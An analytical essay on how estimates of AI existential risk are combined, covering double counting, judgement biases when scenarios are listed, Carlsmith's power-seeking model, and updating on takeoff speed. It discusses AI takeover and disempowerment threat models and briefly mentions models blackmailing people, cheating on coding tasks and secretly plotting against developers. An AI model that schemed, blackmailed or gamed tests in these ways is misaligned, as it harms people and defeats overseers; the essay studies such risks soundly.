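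Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has put his P(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A listener reasoned that if doom includes extinction by 2050, that outcome must make up at least three quarters of Buterin's P(doom). The listener found this overconfident and gave their own figures as 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a share of about 17%. Their estimate of extinction by 2050 was almost the same as Buterin's, although their P(doom) was about five times as high.

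Other estimates are conditional. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans for reducing the danger, from strong political support (Plan A) to almost no dedicated effort (Plan E). Its estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These figures could be combined in a sum weighted by the probability of each plan, but the result would leave out catastrophes that happen without a takeover.

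One commenter on Christiano's list did give figures that cover every outcome, with doom at 31%, a fine outcome at 36% and futures that fit none of their categories at 33%. The 31% includes 24% for takeover. The commenter seems to have set aside the 33%, then taken about 7 points from the remaining 67 for a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse. The other 60 points appear to be split 40 to 60 between AI taking over and people solving alignment first, which gives 24 and 36.

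That sum counts each future once, but the 31% assumes that none of the futures in the unexplained third end in catastrophe. If half of them did, the total would be about 47%. If all of them did, it would reach its maximum of 64%.

An essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum puts P(doom) at 2.6%, counting only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. The essayist gives about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment "in other ways" in the near future. That wording makes the two estimates exclusive, so they can be added to give nearly 11%. The P(doom) alone leaves out about three quarters of that total. The 2.6% has no stated deadline, however, so the sum may combine different periods.

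Breakdowns that name routes but give no figures are more common. The podcaster Liron Shapira (2026) argues that developers will fail to align the first superintelligent systems and that, even if they succeeded, the resulting balance between powerful actors would be lethal. These are successive routes, like Mowshowitz's two phases. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists overlapping dangers, such as AI that deceives its overseers and AI that improves itself faster than humans can follow. One system could do both, so any probabilities given to them couldn't simply be added.

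A survey at an AI safety summit avoided the problem of adding up separate scenarios by asking for a single probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Because the question combined both outcomes, the answers don't show which route respondents feared.

### How often the charge fits

The table covers the estimates in this section that have enough figures to check.

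| Estimate | How the figures relate | Does the author count a risk twice? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Overlapping main figures, then a sum of separate parts | Possibly, within the 9% for deaths without a takeover |
| Christiano, 2026 | A conditional risk, a capability forecast and a one-year risk | No, he doesn't add them |
| Duvenaud, 70–80% | One total with no split by route | No sum to check |
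| Comment with 40% and 10% | Probably overlapping | No, the commenter doesn't add them |
| Growiec and Prettner | Two exclusive paths | No |
| Kokotajlo, 20% and 70% | Nested | No, he doesn't add them |
| Buterin, 9% and 12% | Nested | No, he doesn't add them |
| Greenblatt, 7% to 75% | Conditional risks for different plans | No, he doesn't add them |
| Comment with a 33% catch-all | A partition, with takeover as part of doom | No |
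| Essayist, 2.6% and 8% | Exclusive by wording | No, the essayist doesn't add them |

We found no clear case of an author counting the same risk twice. The closest is Christiano's 46%, where any overlap would be at most 9 percentage points and is probably much smaller. But the table is not a random sample, and people who publish a breakdown may be more careful than those who give only a total, such as Duvenaud. A reader who added up Christiano's main figures, or Kokotajlo's pair, would be double counting. In the authors' own estimates, missing routes to catastrophe, unstated deadlines and loose definitions are much more common than double counting, and a missing route makes the total too low.

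## Whether listing scenarios inflates the risk or misses some of it

The total can be wrong even if the weights are consistent and every future is counted once, because the probabilities come from human judgement. Psychologists have found that people often give an event more probability when they judge its parts one at a time than when they judge it as a whole, so listing possible AI catastrophes could make the overall risk look too high. But a list also omits whatever its author didn't think of, which lowers the total.

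### Parts that add up to more than the whole

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people about causes of death in the United States. Some participants put the probability of death from a natural cause at 58%. Others judged the parts separately, giving 22% to heart attacks, 18% to cancer and 33% to all other natural causes. These three cover every natural death, so they should also have added up to 58%, but they totaled 73%.

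Tversky and Koehler's explanation, in *Support Theory* (1994), is that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which they call its support, written s. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is A's share of the support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Describing A in more detail, or "unpacking" it, tends to increase its support. The detail may remind people of cases they had forgotten, and it makes the cases they already had in mind more vivid. In one experiment, one group judged the probability that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median answer was higher, perhaps because the first group had not thought of hung juries.

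Suppose someone's support for "AI causes an existential catastrophe" is 36 and their support for "it doesn't" is 64, so they put the risk at 36%. If reading a list that names sudden takeover and gradual erosion raises the first figure to 45, their estimate becomes 45/109, or 41%. If they instead read a list of ways humanity might come through safely, the support for safety might rise from 64 to 80, and their estimate would fall to 36/116, or 31%. If they read both lists, their estimate would be 45/125, or 36% again. Support theory therefore gives as much reason to distrust a list of reassuring scenarios as a list of frightening ones.

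The theory makes an exception for an event and its opposite, whose probabilities add up to about 100% even when people judge them separately. Separate estimates of the weights of F and not-F should therefore total about 1, but separate estimates of the weights of ten branches will probably total more. The person making them can at least notice the error, because weights must add up to 1. The probabilities of the routes to catastrophe have no required total, so the person has no such check if 20.5% for takeover and 15.5% for erosion are both too high.

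Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Generating Support* (Eva and Brooks, 1999) describes an experiment in which physicians read a patient's history and assigned probabilities to possible diagnoses. Half saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", while the other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses named. The first group gave "none of the above" a lower probability than the second group gave to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" combined. In a related test, physicians were less likely to recommend a scan when sinusitis was the only diagnosis named.

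The larger figure may still be the more accurate one. Natural causes account for roughly nine in ten American deaths, so the participants who judged the parts were closer to the truth than those who judged the whole. If someone's estimates for separate AI catastrophes add up to 45% but they directly estimate the overall risk at 36%, their estimates are inconsistent, but they can't assume that the 36% is right.

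### How random error inflates a sum

People may not need to favour detailed descriptions for the parts to add up to too much. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the same pattern by random error. In a simple version of the explanation, people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit, and they misread each example with some small probability d. If the true share is p, the average estimate is:

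p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × d = (1 − 2d) × p + d

The first term covers examples that fit and are read correctly. The second covers examples that don't fit but are counted by mistake. Misreading examples raises estimates of probabilities below 50% and lowers estimates of those above it, because when an event is rare, many more examples can be wrongly counted than missed.

If someone divides the event into n parts that can't overlap and judges each one separately, the term d enters the sum n times instead of once. The estimates for the parts therefore add up to (n − 1) × d more than the estimate for the whole. For two parts that cover every possibility, the sum is (1 − 2d) + 2d, which is 1. This fits the experiments in which the estimates for an event and its opposite add up to about 100%.

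The table applies the formula to the running example, with a true risk of 36% and an invented error rate of 5%.

| How the person judges the 36% | Average total |
|---|---|
| As a whole | 37.4% |
| As 2 separate routes | 42.4% |
| As 6 separate scenarios | 62.4% |
| As 12 separate scenarios | 92.4% |

In this model, a longer list raises the total, which it wouldn't do if the estimates were accurate. Nobody has memories of past AI catastrophes to count, so the model may not describe how people forecast one, and the true error could be much smaller. But a longer list would also raise the total for a forecaster who feels uncomfortable giving any scenario less than 5%. Twelve scenarios would then total at least 60%, however far-fetched they were.

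Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeded their estimate for the whole by less when they estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking in how many of 1,000 futures AI would take over may therefore inflate the total less than asking for a percentage. A forecaster can also estimate the overall risk first, divide it among the scenarios, and investigate any mismatch with separate estimates of each scenario. Fixing the total first stops it from growing with the list, but any mistake in it remains.

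### Lists that lower an estimate

Later experiments showed that unpacking an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied how typical the listed examples were. Typical examples didn't change people's estimates, but untypical ones lowered them. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although the two mean the same thing. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people focus on listed diseases such as cirrhosis instead of the more common ones that would otherwise have come to mind, and that "any other disease" doesn't remind them of those.

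In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) also found in six studies that describing an event in more detail could make it seem less likely, especially if people could easily think of the details anyway. They argue that a detailed description is harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

People also tend to give a description a higher probability when its examples are more varied. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai found this in four experiments with 1,115 participants, reported in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. They asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month, naming either Warsaw, Budapest and Prague or the more varied Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki before "some other European city". In a pilot with 86 Italians, the average probability for descriptions without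 examples fell between the averages for the less varied and more varied lists.

These results suggest that people might give a lower estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe if the question's only examples were a paperclip factory and two kinds of robot uprising than if it had no examples. They might give a higher estimate if the examples were a takeover, a gradual loss of influence and an engineered pandemic. Knowing only that a question contains a list is not enough to predict the direction of the bias.

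But a single question that contains a list differs from a sum of separate estimates. Support theory makes a claim about each. If A is the event and B and C are its parts, the theory holds that:

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

The first inequality is about mentioning the parts within one question, and the findings of Sloman and colleagues count against it. The second is about judging the parts separately and adding them up, which is how the 73% for natural causes was obtained. The second applies to someone who judges takeover risk and erosion risk separately and then adds them, so the later experiments give them little reason to think their total isn't too high.

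People are sometimes right to raise an estimate after reading a list. Eva and Brooks argue that a longer list suggests a larger category. It is reasonable to give more probability to a category that seems larger. A reader who first learns of gradual erosion from a list should also raise their overall estimate if they find it plausible.

Some of the effect is harder to defend. Eva and Brooks report an earlier experiment in which students of medicine and automotive technology rated a diagnosis as less likely when alternatives were listed with it. Even alternatives that experts considered implausible had this effect, although plausible ones had a larger effect. Adding far-fetched AI disasters to a list may likewise slightly raise readers' estimates of the overall risk.

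### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers' answers also seem to depend on how the risk is described. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and it worded the question differently for different respondents. Those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity gave a median answer of 5%. Those asked how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome gave a median of 10%.

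The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Chance differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap, but AI Impacts had found the same two medians in a smaller survey the year before. Naming the loss of control may have increased its support by giving respondents a concrete story to think about. The medians probably exaggerate the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight shift in opinion can move the middle answer from 5% to 10%. The averages were closer, at about 16% and 19%.

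A 2021 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that an existential catastrophe from AI had happened, and then to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligence, a slower loss of control, war and deliberate misuse. No single scenario dominated. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers couldn't inflate the overall risk, but respondents may still have given too much probability to the named scenarios and too little to the others.

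Both surveys are several years old, so their figures are weak evidence of what researchers think now, but the wording problem remains. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the same deadly catastrophe under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. This gives a risk for each pace of progress without asking respondents to judge a list of routes, but readers have to guess which routes the experts had in mind.

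### Causes that nobody lists

The evidence about lists also supports the opposite worry, that a list misses some of the risk. The physicians who saw only two named diagnoses gave less weight to everything under "none of the above" than colleagues who saw more of it spelled out. In an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, car mechanics looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Some saw a version with several branches missing. They should have moved all the probability of the missing causes to "other problems", but they moved only about half. People who weren't mechanics did worse.

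If forecasters of AI risk made the same mistake, someone who left gradual erosion off their list would move only about half of its 15.5 percentage points to "other catastrophes", and their total in the running example would be about 28% instead of 36%. A catch-all category doesn't help much if people hardly think about what belongs in it.

A detailed model can also omit whole routes on purpose. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that six conditions would all hold by 2070, each one given the earlier ones:

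- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would do for them (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of these systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
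- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- This loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI but don't meet every condition. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

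Carlsmith's extra point or two doesn't cover every other kind of AI catastrophe. It leaves out people misusing AI and misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power. The model also concerns only a loss of power that nobody intended. It includes some slower takeovers, because it doesn't require a very fast takeoff, but it excludes most cases of gradual erosion in which AI systems do what their owners ask. If a 5% risk of takeover were the only change to the running example, and erosion still ruined 19.5% of the remaining futures, the overall risk would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.195, or about 23.5%. Erosion would then contribute about 18.5 points, far more than Carlsmith's extra point or two.

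Carlsmith never presented the 5% as an overall risk, and warned that the estimates were unstable. Low values for the conditions gave a result of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. Carlsmith's own best guess moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood", and by May 2022 it had risen above 10%. A reader in 2026 who considers the first condition practically met would get about 8% by multiplying the other five probabilities unchanged.

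### Why long products can come out too low

Carlsmith also discusses a bias that can make estimates too low. People may hesitate to give any one condition a very high probability, so each added condition pulls the result down. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier conditions have come true. If misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for instance, a reader should be much more worried about the next condition than they are today.

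As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with only three conditions, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps had no effect, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of the original six conditions and had tried to make the two versions agree.

In the random-error model from *Surprisingly Rational*, errors can greatly distort a product of probabilities when those probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose an argument has six conditions, each with a true probability of 95% given the earlier ones. The probability that all six hold is about 74%. With an error rate of 5%, the average estimate for each condition falls to 90.5%, and multiplying six such estimates gives only 55%. The same error rate lowers Carlsmith's result only from 5.1% to 4.7%, because most of his six probabilities are further from 0 and 1.

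So the same small error can make a sum of unlikely scenarios too high and a product of likely steps too low. People who doubt a high P(doom) tend to worry about the sum, and those who doubt a low one about the product. Both worries are reasonable, but neither justifies rejecting an estimate without looking at how its author reached it.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start instead with the four safeguards in their survival stories. They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so a disaster happens only if all four fail.

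Because the method multiplies the chances of failure, the result is very sensitive to the inputs. A pessimist who gives every safeguard a 10% chance of success calculates a risk 6,561 times as high as an optimist who gives each one 90%, although their estimates for each safeguard differ only ninefold. Giving each safeguard a 60% chance of success when the evidence supports only 50% lowers the calculated risk from 6.25% to 2.6%. Vivid descriptions of how each safeguard would work could easily cause an error of that size, and vivid descriptions of a disaster could cause one in the other direction.

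Cappelen and colleagues use the method mainly to show how much confidence a low estimate requires. Suppose there is an 80% chance that science or a ban stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, which leaves a 20% chance that such AI arrives. Anyone who puts the overall risk below 5% must then believe that safe goals or oversight would save humanity in more than three quarters of those cases. This argument doesn't prove that the risk is at least 5%, but anyone who thinks it is lower must choose which safeguard they trust.

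The definition of catastrophe also affects what the method can miss. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people free in their personal lives. The broader definition used here would include that future if it were permanent. Someone could therefore add up the survival stories correctly and still leave this form of gradual erosion out of the total risk, because the narrower definition treats it as survival.

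### A bound from each side

Dung treats the summed probabilities of destruction stories as a lower bound on the risk, and thinks forecasters should combine it with a list of survival stories. That list will also miss some stories, so the risk estimated from it tends to be too high and can serve as an upper bound.

Dung's example of a survival story that people might overlook is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned. None of them can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single person can take over the world today. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as an unusual kind of oversight. Dung replies that the label matters less than whether the forecaster had such a world in mind when estimating how likely oversight was to succeed. Dung doesn't think adding "some other survival story" to the list solves the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability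 of scenarios they haven't thought of. The mechanics' trouble estimating "other problems" supports that view.

If the estimates are accurate, the two bounds work as Dung describes. In the running example, suppose the three destruction stories are a takeover by a single system (12%), a takeover by a group of systems (8.5%) and gradual erosion (15.5%). Someone who forgets the group takeover gets a total of 27.5%, which is below the true 36%, as it should be.

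Suppose there are also three survival stories. The first is that AI stalls (20%). If it doesn't, people may manage to align or oversee it (40%). If they fail, rival AI systems may hold one another in check and leave humanity a say over its future (25%). The chance that all three stories fail is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75, which is again 36%. Someone who forgets the rival systems gets 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Even with both lists incomplete, they can then place the risk between 27.5% and 48%.

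The bounds are less secure if the listed probabilities are too high. A sum of destruction stories remains a lower bound only if the total overestimate for the listed stories is no larger than the risk from the missing ones. In the experiment on causes of death, the sum of the parts was about 26% higher than the estimate for the whole. If someone overestimates the two listed stories by that proportion, their total rises from 27.5% to about 35%, which is still just below 36%. But if they list all three stories and overestimate each by 26%, they get 45%, which is too high to be a lower bound. A more complete list therefore leaves less room for overestimates, although it gives a more accurate total when the estimates are good.

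The upper bound can fail in the same way. If someone lists all three survival stories and overestimates each conditional chance of success by 26%, the calculated risk is 0.748 × 0.685 × 0.496, or about 25%, which is well below 36% and therefore not an upper bound.

Dung recognises that such errors can happen and proposes a test for them. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. For example, someone who overestimated every story on both complete lists would get a lower bound of 45% and an upper bound of 25%. The test also works on published numbers. Nobody can accept both Carlsmith's 5% and the 0.01% that Cappelen and colleagues calculate for their strongest optimist, unless the difference comes from their definitions of catastrophe. The different time limits don't explain it, because a risk over several thousand years can't be smaller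 than the same risk by 2070.

But two bounds can look sensible and still exclude the right answer. Suppose someone who has read a great deal about AI catastrophes lists all three destruction stories and overestimates each by 26%. They estimate the other survival stories accurately but miss the one in which rival AI systems hold one another in check. Their bounds are 45% and 48%, which don't cross and seem to agree closely, although the true risk in the example is 36%. A second forecaster with the opposite reading habits might list every survival story, overestimate each, and forget group takeovers and most kinds of erosion. If their destruction stories added up to 15%, they would place the risk between 15% and 25%. Each forecaster would pass Dung's test alone, but their ranges would fail it when compared.

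## Whether evidence against one scenario lowers the total

Evidence against a fast, concentrated takeoff should usually change the total risk estimate. It justifies some shift of concern toward gradual erosion, because a world without such a takeoff has dangers of its own, but the weighted sum determines how large that shift should be. Critics suspect that when a fast takeoff starts to look less likely, people who worry about AI just talk about gradual erosion instead and keep the same overall estimate.

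### How far the total moves

Let w be the weight of F, r the conditional risk in F and s the conditional risk in not-F. The overall risk is:

P(D) = w × r + (1 − w) × s = s + w × (r − s)

Suppose new evidence changes the weight from w to w′ but doesn't affect r or s. Subtracting the old total from the new one gives:

change in P(D) = (w′ − w) × (r − s)

The change in the total equals the change in weight times the gap between the conditional risks. In the running example, the gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the person lowers P(F) from 0.3 to 0.1, the total changes by −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04, from 0.36 to 0.32.

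The rule also applies to each route separately. When F becomes less likely, takeover also becomes less likely, because its probability is 0.45 given F and 0.10 given not-F. Erosion becomes more likely, because its probability is 0.05 given F and 0.20 given not-F.

| | P(F) = 0.3 | P(F) = 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.205 | 0.135 | −0.07 |
| Gradual erosion | 0.155 | 0.185 | +0.03 |
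| Overall risk | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.04 |

Erosion gains only three of the seven points that takeover loses, so the person's total should fall by four points. A listener could easily think the total hadn't changed, because the person now has good reason to talk more about erosion, which has gone from the smaller danger to the bigger one. If the person still says 36%, they have either made a mistake or changed their mind about something else.

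To keep the total at 36% with P(F) at 0.1, they would have to raise the conditional risk in not-F from 30% to about 34.4%. They may have learned something that justifies this, but if their only reason is that 36% still feels right, the critics' suspicion is correct. The difference is easiest to tell if they wrote down both conditional risks before the evidence came in.

If the probability of F changes but the risks conditional on F and not-F don't, the total stays the same only if those two risks are equal. Someone who puts the risk at 70% in both cases can consistently ignore all news about takeoff speed. But they must then believe that not-F worlds, including those with a slow takeoff and many actors, are on average as dangerous as a fast, concentrated takeoff. If they instead think not-F is more dangerous, evidence against a fast takeoff should raise their estimate of the total risk.

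Some people see a large gap in the other direction. Logan Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, puts the risk of doom at 2–20%, but at under 1% if human-level AI arrives after 2040. He assumes that people will work out how to control AI if they have another decade with something near today's level. Suppose he put the risk at 15% for an arrival before 2040 and 1% for a later one, and gave the earlier date a weight of 0.8. Lowering that weight to 0.6 would cut his total from about 12% to about 9%, a proportionally larger fall than in the running example. By doom, Zoellner means a universe populated by AI with no moral worth. This definition leaves out much of gradual erosion, which may partly explain why he puts the risk from a later arrival so low.

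Sceptics can lower the total only so far by arguing about takeoff. In the running example, even a proof that F is impossible would lower it only to 30%, because a weighted average can't fall below the lowest value being averaged. To lower it further, they would have to argue that the risk in not-F is smaller.

### Where the lost weight goes

The earlier, finer division of not-F gave a probability of 0.5 to a slow takeoff with many actors, where the risk is 0.4, and 0.2 to everything else, where the risk is 0.05. The total of 32% assumes that the weight F loses is split between these two in proportion to their probabilities, but real evidence rarely divides it that way.

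If F looks less likely because rival companies keep catching up with the leader, the 0.2 of probability it loses goes to the slow takeoff, and the total is 0.05 + 0.28 + 0.01 = 34%. If F looks less likely because the technology has stopped advancing, the 0.2 goes to everything else, and the total is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 27%. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* has the subtitle "And that could be a good thing". In this example, the total would be seven percentage points lower if the data shortage stopped AI progress than if it only gave competitors time to catch up.

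How far the weight of F should move depends on how much more likely the evidence is in one branch than in the other. Bayes' theorem gives the rule in terms of odds:

new odds of F = old odds of F × P(evidence|F) / P(evidence|not-F)

Lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 takes fairly strong evidence. A weight of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7. If an observation is four times as likely in not-F as in F, the odds fall to 3 to 28, which is a weight of just under 0.1.

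An observation that is equally likely in both branches should not change the weight given to each, however striking it is. The growing use of AI in AI research may partly be such an observation. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who take it as a sign of coming rapid acceleration and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, but agrees with its opponents that AI's part in research will grow gradually rather than in one jump. Both sides therefore expected AI to write more and more of the code. They disagree about whether overall progress will then become much faster, so the speed of overall progress is the thing to measure.

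### When slower progress changes the risks themselves

Evidence about takeoff can also change r and s. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in only some circumstances. They compare such AI to Microsoft, which nobody can switch off but which can't take over the world. During that stage, they argue, developers can notice and correct problems, as engineers did with cars and planes. They say developers have already made language models far more controllable by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it.

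Yudkowsky and Soares respond with an analogy to imaginary dragons. However slowly the dragons grow up, once they are mature they will roast the people who tried to enslave them. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody can learn anything about the effect of slow growth from an animal that doesn't exist. That objection is fair, but Barnett and colleagues' own examples are of systems too weak to defeat their makers, and the dispute is about what happens once systems are strong enough to do so.

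Extra time could also make erosion worse. Firms would have longer to replace workers, and governments would have longer to get used to doing without them. Patching may not help much, because it fixes faults, and in the account by Kulveit and colleagues each system may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

Time helps only if people use it. In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on his blog, Windows on Theory. He thinks the best argument for pausing AI development is that safety research could catch up. He is less sure that society would adapt in the meantime, because governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change, and the danger from AI may look to them more like climate change.

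Suppose the person in the running example has lowered P(F) to 0.1 and now thinks that, without a fast, concentrated takeoff, progress will be slower than they had assumed. If this cuts the takeover risk in not-F from 0.10 to 0.05 and raises the erosion risk from 0.20 to 0.23, the total is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.28, or about 30%. If it raises the erosion risk to 0.30 instead, the total is about 36.5%, slightly more than they started with. So a person can lose most of their belief in a fast takeoff and keep the same total without being inconsistent.

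But this defence is easy to misuse. The original 0.20 for erosion in not-F was an estimate for worlds without a fast, concentrated takeoff, so it should already have allowed for the time erosion would have in them. Evidence against F makes those worlds more probable without making them slower. Someone who raises the erosion risk in not-F whenever F looks less likely, because erosion now has more time, is counting the same consideration twice.

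### Causes that the branches share

Some causes raise the risk in every scenario. If alignment is very hard, a takeover is more likely whether AI improves over six months or twenty years. Weak institutions would be bad at quickly stopping a dangerous project and at protecting people's influence over decades.

Suppose the person thinks institutions are equally likely to prove weak or strong, and that this makes no difference to the speed of takeoff. These invented numbers average out to the conditional risks in the running example:

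| Institutions | Risk in F | Risk in not-F | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 + 0.35 = 0.56 |
| Strong | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.16 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 + 0.21 = 0.36 |

Evidence about institutions can change the total more than evidence about takeoff because of the shared cause. If governments handled a serious AI accident well, the person might lower the chance of weak institutions from 1/2 to 1/4. The total would then be 0.25 × 0.56 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 26%, a drop of 10 points, compared with 4 points for the change in P(F). If governments handled the accident badly and the chance rose to 3/4, the total would be 46%.

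The shared cause can also lead people to overestimate the total risk. Someone trying to be careful might estimate each branch on its worst assumptions, using 0.7 for F and 0.5 for not-F, and get 56%. That figure is correct only if institutions are certain to be weak, and this person thinks there is only an even chance of that.

Taking the worst case for each branch is a bigger mistake when the two cases rest on contradictory assumptions. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. In F, the risk is 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. In not-F, the risk is 0.2 if alignment is hard, because nobody trusts AI with much, and 0.4 if it is easy, because obedient AI is so useful that people hand everything to it. The overall risk is 38% if alignment is hard and 34% if it is easy, which again averages 36%. Combining the worst case for each branch gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4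 = 52%, which is too high whether alignment is hard or easy. The journalist who added one camp's takeover figure to the other camp's erosion figure made this mistake, but a person can also make it alone by reading the most frightening scenario of each kind.

A commenter in the discussion of Zoellner's post overlooked shared causes. They argued that AI could cause a mass extinction in dozens of independent ways, each with a chance of around 10%, so the chance that at least one happens is above 99%. But if every one required alignment to be hard, and the probability of that were 50%, the total couldn't be more than 50%.

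### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak's essay begins by imagining that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks how it might have happened. Barak describes five families of bad outcomes, which he says are not mutually exclusive:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- Misaligned AI disempowers people or harms them on a massive scale.
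- A few people gain control over countries that are now democratic.
- AI shifts the balance of power towards authoritarian states.
- Many smaller troubles combine into a disaster with no single cause, which Barak calls a "hot mess".

If things go badly, Barak guesses it will be in the last way. He compares it to the First World War, which grew out of several structural pressures and one immediate trigger, and which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his sketch, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, which slows the building of data centres. Companies then save their scarce computing power for the richest clients. After a terrorist attack carried out with AI, the American government keeps new models off the market, so that only the developers and the national security agencies have them. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes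 it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first.

A future like the one in the sketch could belong to several of Barak's families, so their probabilities can't simply be added. Some of the outcomes may not be existential catastrophes, since an authoritarian power can fall. Barak's guess assumes things have gone badly, so it doesn't imply a high total. He thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

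The estimated risk of a hot mess should respond to evidence, even if someone reluctant to lower it might point out that no single finding could refute the scenario. Barak lists six pressures that could contribute to a hot mess, including lost trust, rising inequality and nuclear powers that fear losing their edge. Suppose each has a 30% chance of becoming severe, independently of the others, and any three together lead to disaster. The risk is then about 26%. If one of the six turns out to be harmless, the risk falls to about 16%. Independence is unrealistic, because in Barak's sketch the pressures worsen one another, but that could mean removing one lowers the risk even more.

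Barak's main practical worry is that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Restricting the best AI to governments and trusted parties may prevent misuse, but it also concentrates power, while wide distribution spreads power but may make misuse easier. In the running example, suppose tight restrictions cut the takeover risk in F from 0.45 to 0.35, but raise the risk in not-F that most people permanently lose their influence from 0.20 to 0.25. The total risk is then 0.40 in F and 0.35 in not-F, so the overall risk rises from 36% to 36.5%. If P(F) were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same restrictions would cut the overall risk from 40% to 37.5%. They lower the overall risk only if P(F) is above one third. Evidence about takeoff speed can therefore reverse the case for a policy even when it barely changes the overall risk.

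Barak expects technical safety work to help in most of the scenarios. Governments need AI to be trustworthy so that they can deploy it and oversee those who use it, and more reliable systems would make a hot mess less volatile. In the example's terms, this work acts on a cause that the scenarios share.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a broader complaint in their essay about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by present methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody can test this theory in time if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of treating each surprise, such as how easily developers got language models to behave in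 a friendly way, as something their theory had always allowed.

The complaint is strongest where Yudkowsky and Soares discuss present systems. They list cases of bad behaviour that they say their theory would predict, including models that blackmailed people or cheated on coding tasks. But they call friendly behaviour very weak evidence, because developers trained the AI to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, when the cookies are consistent with a plot but give no reason to believe in one.

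One commenter on the essay replied that the case for AI risk has to be logical and not empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Such an argument can be sound, but anyone who makes it should still say how their estimate would respond to evidence. The law of total probability applies to observations too, so today's estimate is an average of the estimates the person should have after each possible observation, weighted by how likely that observation is. If seeing something would raise the estimate, failing to see it must lower it. Suppose the person in the running example gives a 10% chance to discovering next year that a leading AI has been secretly plotting against its developers, and would then raise the total from 36% to 54%. If the year passes without that discovery, the total must fall to 34%, because 0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.36.

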